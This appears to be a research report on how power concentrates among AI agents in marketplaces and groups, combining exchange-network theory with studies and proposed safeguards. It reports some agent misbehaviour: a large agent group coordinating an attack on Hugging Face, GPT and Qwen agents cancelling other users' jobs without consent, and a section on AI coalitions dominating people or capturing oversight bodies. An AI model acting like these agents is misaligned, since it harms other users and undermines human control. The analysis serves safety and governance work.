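Early arrival doesn't explain the leadership well either. The founder was there first but gave up its role, and the successor came ten hours later. Position better explains the successor's rise, because the founder explicitly handed over the role and left it notes. But that position did not make the successor a leader of the next project, the attack on Hugging Face. It sent some assignments but was not one of the main coordinators.

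One of the agents that coordinated the attack became important after making a major technical advance. Like agent B in the spreadsheet marketplace, it could have gained its following through luck rather than greater ability, since hundreds of nearly identical agents were working on the same problem and one of them was bound to succeed first.

The group's customs also made leaders easier to replace. Agents named an owner for each shared piece of work, and others could ask for a pause or veto a plan. Once, an owner stopped responding when its team needed a decision. A teammate announced a countdown and took over when no one vetoed. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. These customs did not always work, as when another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan before going ahead.

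The investigators had only six days at OpenAI to examine more than 70,000 messages and files. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them and found those agents often unreliable. They also did not have time to use most of their analysis of team structure. The figures of 20 and 5 percent are uncertain because they combine two ways of identifying assignments. The data covered slightly over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

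The group's growth also ended abruptly early on 12 July, when a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same time, probably because of an outside process. All eleven agents that the analysis identified as the most important coordinators of the attack had stopped by then, so the records would not show whether one of them was about to pull ahead of the rest.

### Which cases show snowballing

| Case | What formed | Evidence of snowballing |
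|---|---|---|
| Six agents answering questions (Guo and colleagues) | Several small groups | None, and success could not strengthen a group |
| Three or four agents sharing a resource (Mori and Johnson) | Types of behaviour, not groups | Cannot tell, because agents could not join one another |
| Seven agents with a grouping rule (Johnson) | Two rival groups and a loner | None, since neither group absorbed the other |
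| Religious communities on Moltbook (*Agents in the Wild*) | Many loose communities | Cannot tell whether members acted together |
| Sellers setting prices (Anthropic) | One coalition of all the sellers | Cannot tell, because there were no other sellers to recruit |
| Three agents with conflicting goals (Anthropic) | Three rivals, often followed by a truce | None |
| The July 2026 group (METR) | One large group with many teams | Fast growth, but no lasting concentration on one leader |

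Only the July group comes close to snowballing, and its members gathered around a project more than around any one agent. The clearest rival groups, Johnson's, depended on a rule he had written into the software.

None of these cases could fully test whether a coalition snowballs around the most capable agent. Such a test would need agents of different ability that can form groups, turn others away and carry their gains into the next round. Researchers could give the early lead to the most capable agent in half the runs and to an average one in the rest. If coalitions grew equally large in both, the early lead would be the likely cause. If they grew only around the most capable agent, that would be the first direct evidence for the snowball claim.

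## When a central agent gains power over the others

A central agent's power over the agents that choose it depends on their outside options, meaning what each of them would get after leaving. If another agent would serve them equally well, they can leave as soon as the central agent asks for too much, so it may have no power over them even if they all choose it.

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that power belongs to a relationship and not to a person. The theory rests on one equation:

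power of A over B = dependence of B on A

B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants what A provides. It falls with how easily B could get the same thing elsewhere, taking into account what B would lose by switching. Two agents that badly need each other both have a lot of power, but neither has an advantage. Emerson also treated power as a potential that shows only when A demands something B would rather refuse, so a central agent may be powerful even if it has never made such a demand.

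### Central but weak

In 1983 Karen Cook, Emerson and two colleagues tested whether the most central position in a network is also the most powerful. Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel (2016) write in *Social Exchange Networks* that this design became the standard for later experiments. The researchers randomly assigned people to fixed positions. In each round, linked participants exchanged offers on how to divide a fixed number of points. Each person could make only one deal per round, and two people who failed to agree got nothing. The researchers also limited what participants knew, so that a wish to be fair would affect the results less.

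The main links in the five-person network formed a line. If we number the people 1 to 5 along it, person 3 is the most central and lies on the shortest route between four pairs of the others. Persons 2 and 4 each lie between only three pairs, but they came to earn more than person 3.

Five people can make at most two deals in a round, so at least one person goes without a deal. Person 1 can deal only with person 2, and person 5 only with person 4, so persons 2 and 4 always have a fallback partner. Person 3 has to outbid person 1 or person 5 to get a deal, so is no better placed than the people at the ends.

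An earlier experiment by Cook and Emerson gave everyone the same number of links and varied what the links were worth. When all links were equally valuable, the gap between the central person's earnings and the others' shrank to almost nothing. When links to the centre were worth more than the rest, the gap lasted. Later research found that power also falls as a network becomes denser, presumably because more links give people more alternatives. The exact size of an advantage is harder to predict, and a formal version of Emerson's theory ranked ninth in a 2008 comparison of ten theories of exchange networks.

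Most of these experiments allowed one deal per round, but an AI agent may deal with everyone at once if its operator can copy it, so that case needs a different example.

### One hub and four workers

Suppose a hub produces 1 unit with each worker, so the hub and four workers produce 4 units. Without the hub, the workers produce nothing. If the agents join in a random order, two workers on average arrive before the hub, so its Shapley value is 2 units and each worker's is half a unit. In the core, the set of stable splits, the hub can get anything from 0 to 4 units. Neither side can produce anything without the other, so the split depends on bargaining.

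Adding a second hub that is just as good and has room for all four workers leaves total output at 4, but the core then gives each hub nothing and each worker 1 unit. If the first hub kept anything, the workers and the second hub could drop it, still produce 4 units and share what it had kept. The Shapley value is less extreme and gives each hub two-thirds of a unit.

Most real cases lie between these two.

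| What the workers could do instead | Most the first hub can keep in the core |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because there is no second hub | 4 |
| Move to an equal hub, at a cost of 0.3 units each | 1.2 |
| Move freely to a hub that produces 10 percent less | 0.4 |
| Move freely to an equal hub | 0 |

All four workers could be working with the first hub in every row, so the number of links would be the same each time. The hub can keep at most what each worker would lose by leaving, so its power depends more on how easily workers can replace it than on how many work with it. The table assumes that the hubs compete. If one operator runs both, it can set the same terms on each, leaving the workers in the same position as in the top row.

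A hub can also be powerful because its time is scarce. Suppose four workers compete for one place with a single hub, so total output is 1 unit. In the core, the hub gets everything. If the workers agree to bargain as one, the hub's Shapley value is only half. Cook and Gillmore (1984) similarly found that in a three-person network, the two weaker people tended to unite against the stronger one, especially when the imbalance was severe, and the two sides then split the profit almost equally. An agent that its operator can copy without limit may therefore attract more partners than a scarce one but have less power over each, because its partners don't have to compete for its time.

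Emerson listed such coalitions as one of four ways to reduce an imbalance of power. The weaker side can also want less of what the stronger side provides, find another source, or make the stronger side value the relationship more. Emerson thought that imbalance was unstable, because having power encourages the stronger side to use it, which provokes these responses. If that is right, a hub that exploits its partners should start to lose its hold on them. But the weaker side may instead find ways to make the demands less painful, which leaves the imbalance in place. For example, an operator might reorganise all its files to suit a hub's format. This would make the hub's requests easier to meet, but it would also make leaving the hub harder.

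### What makes a hub hard to leave

A central agent weakens its partners' alternatives when it controls information. In the basic teams studied in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a manager agent was linked to eight coding agents that had no links to one another. In a marketplace with that structure, a partner could not easily learn that another got better terms, or propose that they all leave together.

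Records that partners can't take with them work like the moving cost in the table. If an agent's ratings exist only on the hub's platform, it starts with no ratings elsewhere. If the hub has a year of notes on a customer's files, the customer must teach a new agent everything again.

Permissions can give an agent power even if nobody chose it as a partner. For example, an agent with sole access to a payment account can stop the others from paying for anything.

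A hub can widen its lead over its closest rival by reinvesting its gains. In the example where the rival produces 0.9 units per worker, the hub produces 1 unit with each of its four workers and can keep up to 0.4 units in total. If it spends its earnings on a better model that raises its output to 1.1 units per worker, it can keep up to 0.8 units, which doubles its power over the same four workers. A rival that rents the same model would cancel the gain.

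### Do stronger models win better bargains?

A capable agent could also do well by bargaining better. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.5 with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in its week-long market among employees. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, differences of 12 to 13 percent of the average price. It also completed about two more deals per person. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated the two models' deals 4.05 and 4.06. People who don't notice they are getting worse deals have little reason to look for another agent, so a bargaining advantage might last. Anthropic asks whether such an advantage could compound existing inequality, which a one-week market can't show.

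*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found a similar pattern among Qwen models, where the larger ones got better deals as both buyers and sellers. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained over supply contracts 9,840 times. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer took 37.9 percent of the gains, and the weaker GPT-5-mini took 35.2 percent. But the stronger model's advantage does not always hold between developers. Alibaba's highly capable flagship Qwen model kept only 27 percent when it sold to other developers' flagships, while Google's kept 48 percent.

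More capable models did make fewer bad mistakes. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 percent for mid-tier models and none for flagship models.

How agents divided the gains depended far more on their patience than on the choice of model. Liang and Xu told the agents how much value each side would lose through delay, and these settings accounted for 90 percent of the variation that the study's design could explain. An agent that loses little by waiting depends less on the deal, so this result fits Emerson's theory well.

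Models don't always use their leverage, though. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), models bargained as buyers and sellers with stronger or weaker alternatives and more or less time. They conceded more from a strong position than from a weak one. They may have overlooked their leverage because the experiment described it in words, whereas Liang and Xu gave exact payoff formulas. The models were also older than Liang and Xu's. A hub that treats its partners well today may do so only because it doesn't recognize its power, and that could change with its next upgrade.

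### When a centre helps

Groups without a central agent often fail when they have to set priorities. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, gave 4 to 16 researchers one agent each and had the agents share an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30 percent of the best possible value, while a single agent that served every researcher achieved 64 percent.

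The experimenters then added a lead with no jobs of its own. In some runs only the lead had tools that could change jobs, and in others it could only give advice. Teams with either kind of lead did better than leaderless teams at every size. When the experimenters also told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams of 4 and 8 beat the single agent, but teams of 16 did not. Since advice alone helped, a group can get much of the benefit of a central agent without giving it exclusive permissions.

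In other tasks, a lead added little. When agents ordered food or booked trips together, letting only a lead check out fixed 47 percent of previously failed Opus 5 runs, but simply rerunning them fixed 46 percent. A software check that blocked the purchase until the buying agent had read its messages fixed 73 percent. When agents had to merge code fixes before a deadline, Opus 5 teams did about as well without a lead once every agent knew the order of priority.

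Removing the central agent also doesn't stop agents from overpowering one another. In the shared-budget task, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

Srinivasan and colleagues make a case for central responsibility for safety. They had teams of AI agents write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a target for catching cases and a cost limit that made the target impossible to reach. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for those written by a single agent. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program or to fix a danger they found.

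The manager was already the hub of these teams, but telling coders to report safety concerns to it did not close the gap. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by about 26 percentage points on average. The gain was 32 points when the manager also wrote a safety specification. The benefit seems to come from giving an agent a clear duty and the authority to carry it out, and that agent does not have to be the hub.

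In both studies the researchers appointed the lead agents, told them what to achieve for the group, and tested them only in teams of Claude models. An agent that became central because others kept choosing it would have no assigned duty to the group. The results therefore support appointing a leader more than letting one emerge.

### One dominant coalition, or law and trade?

The most serious worry about concentrated power is that AI agents could form a single coalition that dominates everyone else, including people. Agents that share a model, or can inspect one another's code, might cooperate more closely than people can. Better cooperation would win the coalition more resources, which would give outsiders a reason to join. Once it included most of the capable agents, outsiders could not resist it.

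One reply is that agents with unequal power and different values tend to develop law, trade and compromise, because even a strong agent usually does better under law than in a fight. On this view, the ability to coordinate will also improve gradually and differ between AI systems, so people would notice power concentrating early enough to respond. *Coalitional agency*, a speculative essay mainly about how competing goals inside one mind might bargain, adds that weak members of a coalition can keep their influence over much smarter ones if they secured it early. It also notes the difficulty of making such a bargain binding without an outside enforcer.

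Most evidence of close cooperation comes from agents with the same model and similar tasks. Nearly all the agents in the July 2026 group ran on one model, and the Cooperative AI Foundation describes other incidents in which copies of a model worked together during safety tests. Agents that served different users did much worse. In the shared-budget task, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66 percent in teams of 4 to 10 percent in teams of 16. This weakness may not last, since Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* predicts that developers will train agents to cooperate.

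Better cooperation would not explain why all the agents end up on the same side. Copies of one developer's model could unite against copies of another's, and the two coalitions would need a further reason to merge. A large coalition of copies with a single operator is easier to imagine, and it would be dangerous even if other agents stayed outside it.

The reply also has weaknesses, because power can jump even when an ability improves gradually. In the four-agent expulsion game, the strongest agent gained nothing when its strength rose from 6 to 11, but it took everything once it was stronger than the other three combined. People may also have little time to respond, since the July message board attracted dozens of agents within hours.

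Whether agents do better under law than by fighting depends on how much a fight destroys. In Polborn and Polborn's example with strengths of 20, 35 and 45, the middle agent joined the attack on the weakest because doing so raised its expected share from 35 to about 35.5 percent. That example assumes fighting destroys nothing. If it destroyed even 2 percent of the prize, the middle agent would do better to keep the peace. The strongest agent would still gain from the attack, but the middle agent would no longer join it.

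Law also protects weak agents only if stronger ones need them or have reason to fear them. The hub in the earlier example has to share with its workers because it produces nothing alone. If it could replace them with copies of itself, it would no longer have to share, and the strongest agents might develop laws among themselves that excluded the rest.

Some agents have worked out their own rules. The July group let members veto one another's plans, and three copies of Mythos 5 with conflicting instructions almost always reached a truce. But those copies were equals, and the July agents mostly wanted the same things, so neither case tests the reply's central claim about agents that differ in both power and values. For now, agents mostly operate under human law and on platforms that people control. The reply is much more convincing while people can still enforce those rules than it would be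 if agents had to invent and enforce their own.

### Questions to ask about a hub

A central agent can do most of the work in a population without harming anyone, provided its work is accurate. These questions help to tell whether concentration is harmful.

1. How much would a typical partner lose by moving to the next-best agent tomorrow? If the answer is very little, the hub has little power, however large its share of the work.
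2. Does the next-best agent have room for the hub's partners, and does it have a different operator? If not, it may not be a real alternative.
3. Can partners find and contact one another without going through the hub?
4. What can only the hub do, and what would stop if it refused?
5. Has the hub raised its prices or worsened its terms without losing partners? That would be strong evidence of power, but a hub that has never tried may be just as powerful.
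6. Is the work that partners send to the hub widening its lead over the next-best agent?
7. Does the hub have a duty to the whole group, and can someone replace it if it fails in that duty?

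## Safeguards against concentration and what each costs

Someone who finds a hub doing harm can act at many points, from the list of candidates that choosers see to the laws that the hub's operator must obey. Milder measures are worth trying first because they are easier to undo if they turn out to be mistakes. The options depend on who governs the agents, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*. An organisation that runs every agent can impose any rule it likes. Organisations that share a marketplace have to agree on its rules. An open network has no central authority, so most safeguards there need public infrastructure or collective action.

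### Changing what choosers see

Suppose a marketplace shows agents in proportion to their past traffic. Ten agents have received 100 units so far, and the hub has 60 of them, so the hub gets 60 percent of the exposure. The platform can set an exposure floor by adding *c* units to every agent's score. The hub's share of exposure is then

(60 + c) / (100 + 10c)

Adding a floor of 10 units cuts the hub's share to 35 percent, and a floor of 40 cuts it to 20 percent. No floor can push it below 10 percent, which is an equal share. The administrator in Zhang and Krishnamurthy's experiment used a small floor of this kind.

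A fixed floor lowers the hub's exposure only once. If new traffic follows exposure, a hub with a floor of 10 keeps getting about 35 percent of the exposure, and its share of all traffic falls gradually from 60 percent towards 35. To lower that share further, the platform has to raise the floor as traffic grows. If the floor always equalled a tenth of all traffic, the hub's share would eventually fall to 10 percent, unless choosers preferred the hub to the other agents they saw.

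The better a hub is than the other agents, the more overall success falls when its share of exposure is cut. If the hub succeeds at 90 percent of jobs and the others at 80 percent, and each agent's share of jobs matches its share of exposure, cutting the hub's share from 60 to 35 percent lowers overall success from 86 to 83.5 percent. Reserving places for newcomers can lower success by less. Suppose a list has ten places, choosers pick evenly among them, and the platform gives one place to a newcomer that succeeds 70 percent of the time instead of 80. Overall success then falls by one percentage point. The rule fails if an agent can keep the newcomer's place indefinitely by registering again under a new name.

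Some of the best evidence on exposure comes from a simulated freight market. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 language-model agents each shipped one load a day for 30 days. Each agent ranked three of 20 carriers, and its load went to the first one with room. Carriers raised prices when they had to turn work away, and they collected ratings from the customers they served. Concentration was the share of recent first choices that went to the three most popular carriers, which would be about 18 percent if agents chose at random.

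On the first day, before the market had any history of its own, the top three carriers got 79 percent because the agents read similar lists and reached similar conclusions. By the end of the month, their share had fallen to about 45 percent.

Adding a popularity score to each listing made no clear difference, but the listings already gave the number of reviews behind each rating, so the agents could judge popularity without the score. The result is therefore only weak evidence that hiding popularity would achieve little in such a market. A platform that wanted to hide popularity would have to hide review counts too, and choosers could then no longer tell a rating based on four jobs from one based on four hundred. Hiding popularity probably matters more when choosers know little else about the candidates, as in Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's networks.

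Shuffling the list made no clear difference either. It can still help where agents choose straight from a page, as Allouah and colleagues' shopping agents did, but it only shares out the benefit of a good position and doesn't make agents choose more carefully. It also doesn't reduce the advantage of making the first offer, which the buyers that Bansal and colleagues tested mostly took. To reduce that advantage, a platform could hold all the offers for thirty seconds and deliver them together, though this would delay the start of each job by thirty seconds.

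Shorter lists had a larger effect. When each GPT agent saw up to ten carriers drawn at random, the top three got 26 to 31 percent of first choices, compared with 43 percent when it saw all twenty. Gemini agents gave the top three 51 percent with the full list, while Claude agents gave them at most 31 percent at any list length. Short lists work mainly by leaving out the favourite most of the time. With three of the twenty carriers on each list, any one carrier appears only 15 percent of the time.

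Shippers also did better with short lists, but this result may not carry over to other markets. A carrier's reliability affected only its ratings, so shippers lost nothing by using an unreliable one. In a real marketplace, hiding the best agent from 85 percent of customers would cause more jobs to fail.

### Capping how much work an agent can take

A cap limits the hub's share directly. Suppose again that the hub succeeds at 90 percent of its jobs and the others at 80 percent. If the hub does 60 percent of the work, overall success is

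0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 80 = 86 percent

If a cap cuts the hub's share to 20 percent, overall success falls from 86 to 82 percent. In return, a fault in the hub affects a fifth of the work instead of three-fifths, and its rivals earn income they can spend on improving. The cap would raise success if the hub were worse than its rivals. Similarly, weakening the central role in the Cornell experiment helped only when that role was unreliable.

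Each freight carrier had a natural limit on how much it could carry in a day. In one run, the first day's favourite fell from 74 percent of first choices to about 12 percent. Some of the overflow went to carriers without a good record. One of these had a true reliability of 90 percent but started with a rating of 25 percent from four early reviews. It carried 81 loads and finished the month with a rating of 84 percent. When Ezaki and colleagues slowed price changes to a fifth of the usual rate, the favourite lost its lead more slowly but ended up with a similar share, so the capacity limits seem to be the main reason work spread to other carriers.

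With the cap, the average price shippers paid rose from 0.53 to 0.96 per unit of freight, and their gains halved. When the list also showed how much room each carrier had left that day, the top three carriers got 29 percent of first choices instead of 46 percent, and shippers' average gain per unit rose from 0.19 to 0.41. Shippers could see that the favourite was filling up and chose another carrier before it turned them away. A platform that imposes a cap should therefore show how much room is left under it. The benefit may be smaller in practice, because all 50 shippers had nearly the same instructions and real customers would probably crowd together less.

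### How neural networks share out work

Engineers have dealt with a similar problem inside language models for years. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of many small networks called experts. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) traces the idea to 1991, when Jacobs and colleagues combined several networks using a gate that set the weight of each one's output. In that design, every expert usually worked on every input, so no expert could become overloaded.

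In 2017 Shazeer and colleagues had the router pick only a few experts for each input, which made much larger models practical. It also created a snowball effect, because an expert learns only from the tokens it receives. The experts that the router picks early improve, and the rest hardly learn. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) notes that routers without a balancing mechanism usually send work to only a small subset of experts. According to *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026), the busy experts also become bottlenecks.

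The standard remedy adds a penalty for imbalance to the quantity that training tries to minimise. For N experts, the penalty is

α × N × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N)

where fᵢ is the share of tokens that expert *i* receives, Pᵢ is the average probability that the router assigns to it, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are four experts and the two shares are equal for each. The penalty is α if the experts split the work evenly and 2.08α if one of them gets 70 percent and the others 10 percent each.

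If α is too small, the penalty has little effect, and if it is too large, the model gets worse at its main task. The router has a list of numbers for each expert that determines which tokens it sends there. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) found that the penalty made these lists nearly three times as similar as a gentler method did. Forcing the router to share out the work therefore made it worse at distinguishing the experts.

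The gentler method adjusts the experts' routing scores. After each batch, training lowers the score of every overloaded expert by a small step and raises the score of every underused one. These adjustments affect which experts the router picks but not how much weight their outputs receive. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, relies mainly on this method and keeps only a very weak penalty. When the model is in use, the software also copies the busiest experts, which spreads their load without sending any token to a second-choice expert. Li describes a similar mixture as common practice in 2026, with balancing over large batches, score adjustments in some models, and experts that the software can copy or move while the model runs.

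Some systems instead capped the number of tokens each expert could process. The software dropped tokens over the cap or passed them on without the expert's contribution. Later software made caps unnecessary by letting experts handle uneven loads efficiently.

A marketplace could borrow the handicap by taking a few points off an overloaded agent's ranking until its share falls. It could also borrow the practice of balancing load over large batches. An agent that prepares tax returns should be busy in tax season, just as a chemistry expert should be busy when the text is about chemistry, so a platform should measure shares over months instead of days. Copying is a less useful precedent because it shortens the queue for a popular agent but leaves the agent's operator with the whole share. Unlike agents in a marketplace, experts inside a network also have one owner and can't raise their prices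 or register under a second name.

### Reputation that fades and moves

An agent can keep a lead for too long if nothing on its record expires. Suppose an established agent has done 1,000 jobs a month for a year when a rival starts doing the same number. Three months later, the established agent has 15,000 jobs on its record and the rival has 3,000. If every job instead loses half its weight each month, the weighted totals are about 2,000 and 1,750, which better reflects the equal amounts of work the two agents now do.

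Giving old jobs less weight makes ratings less precise. An agent that does 20 jobs a month and succeeds at 80 percent of them has done 240 jobs after a year, which gives its success rate a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points. If each job's weight halves every month, the record is only as informative as about 60 equally weighted jobs, and the standard error doubles to about 5 points, as large as agent A's lead in the spreadsheet marketplace. A platform with few jobs per agent should therefore reduce the weight of old jobs slowly. It should also keep serious violations on record for longer than ordinary ratings, or an agent that cheats could wait for the violation to disappear from its record.

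A record that agents can take with them makes a hub easier to leave. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues suggest using verifiable credentials. A marketplace signs a statement about an agent's work, the agent stores it, and another marketplace checks the signature. This works only if the second marketplace trusts the first. The agent may also show only its good credentials, and a hub can use a portable record to carry its lead into a new market.

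The ERC-8004 registries let agents carry a public record between platforms, but an operator can fake that record cheaply. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* put the median cost of manipulating a reputation at 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on BSC and Base. An agent's owner is not allowed to review it, but can open another wallet and do so anyway. The study flagged 59 to 91 percent of reviewers, depending on the chain, as identities that acted together. Without their reviews, 87 percent of the rated agents on Base would have no valid feedback. Reviewers can already attach proof of payment. Making this compulsory would raise the cost of a fake review, although an operator could still pay itself for jobs that never happened.

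Honest ratings may not spread work more evenly either. Concentration in the freight market was about the same whether shippers saw live ratings, ratings frozen on the first day or each carrier's true reliability. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) found that private reputation systems had only small benefits in a market for expert services, where single experts attracted the vast majority of customers.

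Easy exit limits a hub's power even if nobody leaves. In the example of one hub and four workers, a moving cost of 0.3 units per worker let the hub keep up to 1.2 units. If common file formats and communication standards cut the moving cost to 0.1, the hub can keep at most 0.4. But an operator has less reason to spend a month learning a customer's files if the customer can take the notes to a rival the next day. Exit fails as a safeguard when the other agents have no spare capacity or belong to the same operator.

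### Limiting permissions and resources

Limits on permissions interfere more, because they block actions that an agent's partners may want it to take. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every agent register a role, such as data analyst, and that the marketplace's software allow only the actions and information that the role requires. To reach an agent with access to data, for example, an agent that runs code would have to use a gateway that the marketplace monitors.

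Separate roles are most useful where a single mistake can be expensive. Suppose a large payment needs approval from two agents, each of which misses 1 percent of fraudulent payments. If their mistakes are independent, one fraudulent payment in 10,000 gets through, but if they run on the same model and make the same mistakes, one in 100 does. The two agents should therefore run on different models and preferably have different operators. A second check also blocks more honest payments. If each agent independently rejects 2 percent of them, together they reject almost 4 percent.

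A platform could also limit how much critical work runs on any one model family, so that a faulty update can't stop everything at once. Some jobs would then go to a second-best model. Using a mixture of models to choose partners is less promising. Ezaki and colleagues divided the shippers among GPT, Claude and Gemini, and concentration did not clearly fall. In other runs, all three models picked the same favourite on the first day when given the same carriers.

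*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes marketplaces that automatically tighten limits on resources when they detect warning signs, such as one group taking most of the computing power or an agent creating new agents very quickly. A marketplace could first charge more for transactions or slow an agent's requests, then isolate the agent, and in an emergency pause all nonessential activity. A false alarm would interrupt honest work. Because agents might learn to stay just below a fixed limit, Tomašev and colleagues recommend hiding the exact triggers and changing them over time, but honest operators would then have to plan around limits they don't know.

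There is reason to limit a hub's permissions even when it behaves well, because others may try to exploit its position. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), networks of agents settled on a shared name for something, and then agents that stubbornly used another name were added. Changing the group's choice took fewer of these stubborn agents, or at least no more, when they were at the hubs than when they were elsewhere. A hub can still be useful without exclusive permissions, like the advice-only leads in Paliskara and colleagues' experiments.

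### Rules from outside the platform

Some proposals would change the terms on which agents compete. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user the same amount of a virtual currency, which their agents would use to bid for shared resources such as computing power. Ideally, no user would then prefer another user's share. But a more capable agent could still bid more skilfully, and dividing resources fairly can lower the total benefit, a loss that economists call the price of fairness.

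To prevent monopoly, *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes extra checks on any agent, operator or group that seeks too much power, and a tax on excessive accumulation of computing power. It also proposes charging agents for the burdens they place on others. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with near-duplicates would pay a higher fee than one that adds something new. It is hard to decide how much power is excessive, since a hub may be large because it does its job well.

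A more drastic option is to have a central procedure assign partners instead of letting agents choose freely. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) compared several such procedures with free negotiation and concluded that markets of agents need designed rules to avoid failure. It also cautions that some rules may have been too complicated for the models to follow.

Existing competition law covers some of what a hub might do. In both the European Union and the United States, an operator may become dominant by offering a better agent, but it may not agree on prices with its rivals or use its dominance to shut them out, for instance by forbidding its customers to hire anyone else. A snowball in which every agent freely chose the best partner would probably break no law. It is also unclear whether the law could reach sellers whose agents match one another's prices without communicating,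 because it generally requires some kind of agreement. Baronchelli similarly argues that, in agent markets generally, standard terms emerge from thousands of bargains without anyone authorising them, even though people authorise each bargain their agents make.

The European Union's Digital Markets Act also places duties on very large platforms. Companies that the European Commission designates as gatekeepers may not rank their own services above rivals' and must let users take their data elsewhere. These duties resemble neutral exposure and easy exit. A young agent marketplace would normally be too small for designation, so its hub could become entrenched before the duties applied.

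Enforcement can also be slow. In 2010 the European Commission opened an investigation into how Google treated rival shopping services, and the final court judgment came in 2024. Most of today's agents will be obsolete long before a case of that length ends. Competing operators can't agree to limit one another's shares instead, because competition law treats dividing up a market as a serious offence. A platform acting alone has more freedom to set a cap.

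Any body that can cap, tax or ban agents becomes a centre of power. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could capture it and disable the safeguards or use them as weapons. Baronchelli would divide the powers among institutions instead of giving them to a single authority or a few platforms, and would ensure that people harmed by many agents at once can reach someone who can remedy the harm. Dividing the powers makes capture harder but may slow urgent decisions.

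### One operator under many names

Most of these rules fail if an operator can split one agent into several. A 20 percent cap on each agent doesn't stop an operator from running three copies and getting 60 percent of the work. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack.

A hub can even benefit from a safeguard by splitting into several identities. If the hub with 60 of the 100 units of past traffic splits into six identities that share those 60 units, each identity receives the exposure floor.

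| Units added to every identity | Hub's exposure as one agent | Exposure as six identities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 35% | 48% |
| 40 | 20% | 43% |

The higher the floor, the more the operator gains by splitting, and the nine honest agents that the floor was meant to help bear the loss.

The most direct defence is to apply floors and caps to operators. *Distributional AGI Safety* would require every agent to have a cryptographic identity tied to the verified legal identity of its owner. If the platform gave each owner a single floor, the hub would gain nothing by splitting. An operator could still hide behind several companies, and owners would lose some privacy. On an open network, there may be nobody with the authority to verify identities.

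Other defences make each identity harder or more expensive to create. A platform could require a deposit, but $100 for each of six identities is trivial for a large operator and may discourage a small newcomer. *Virtual Agent Economies* discusses ways to prove that an account belongs to a unique person, such as scanning an iris or asking verified members to vouch for a new one. This proof doesn't show whom the person is working for, so an operator could pay a hundred people to register.

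*AgentValve* (2026) limits what an operator can gain by adding identities. It traces how much trust honest agents extend to others, and the total they extend to a group of identities doesn't grow when the group adds members. If honest agents have put at most $50 at risk with an operator's agents, the limit is $50 whether the operator has one agent or a thousand. Honest newcomers face the same limit, so they may struggle to get their first job until someone trusts them.

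### Do caps protect weak agents at users' expense?

Critics of a cap can fairly object that it sends users to worse agents to keep those agents in business. In the example above, the cap lowers overall success from 86 to 82 percent. If a correct result is worth $1, that costs an average of 4 cents per job.

Whether users bear that cost depends on the hub's price. If the hub charges the same as its rivals, users lose the full 4 cents. If it already charges 10 cents more, the premium offsets its whole advantage for customers, and the hub's operator loses the 4 cents instead. A cap is therefore easiest to justify when the hub charges a high premium and hardest when it offers better service for the same price. A cap may also raise prices, as can happen in the freight market when popular suppliers run out of capacity.

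A cap lowers success less if the platform saves the hub's limited places for the jobs where the hub helps most. Suppose the hub's advantage is 20 points on a fifth of the jobs and 7.5 points on the rest, which still averages 10 points. If the hub does only that fifth, overall success is 84 percent, so the cap lowers it by 2 points instead of 4.

Users may also gain later if the extra work helps the other agents improve. If their success rate rose from 80 to 85 percent, overall success under the cap would return to 86 percent. A platform that makes this claim should set a date to test it. If the other agents have not improved by then, the objection is right and the platform should lift the cap.

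### Testing a rule before adopting it

A platform can test a rule in a simulation much like the freight market, as long as an agent's ability affects whether its jobs succeed.

1. Build the population from the platform's own logs, with realistic abilities, prices and capacities. The choosing agents should use the same models and instructions as on the platform.
2. Run the market with and without the rule, using the same agents and the same stream of jobs each time.
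3. Halfway through, add a newcomer that is better than the hub, and record how long it takes to overtake it.
4. In separate runs, remove the hub without warning and record how long overall success takes to recover.
5. Repeat the runs with an operator that splits its agent into several identities.

Using the same agents in both versions saves a lot of computing. Ezaki and colleagues found that 76 percent of the variation in final concentration came from which set of carriers a run had. If another market varied as much, detecting a 5-point change in the top three agents' share would take roughly 60 runs of each version with fresh agents every time, but only 15 to 20 pairs of runs that share the same agents. Ezaki and colleagues had only five runs for most of their comparisons, so they could easily have missed modest effects.

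The platform should compare concentration, task success and recovery time together, because a rule that improves one can worsen another. Suppose that if the hub disappears, the nine ordinary agents can immediately double their usual workload, then add capacity for another 5 percent of all jobs each day. Jobs that no agent can take count as failures.

| | No cap | 20 percent cap |
|---|---|---|
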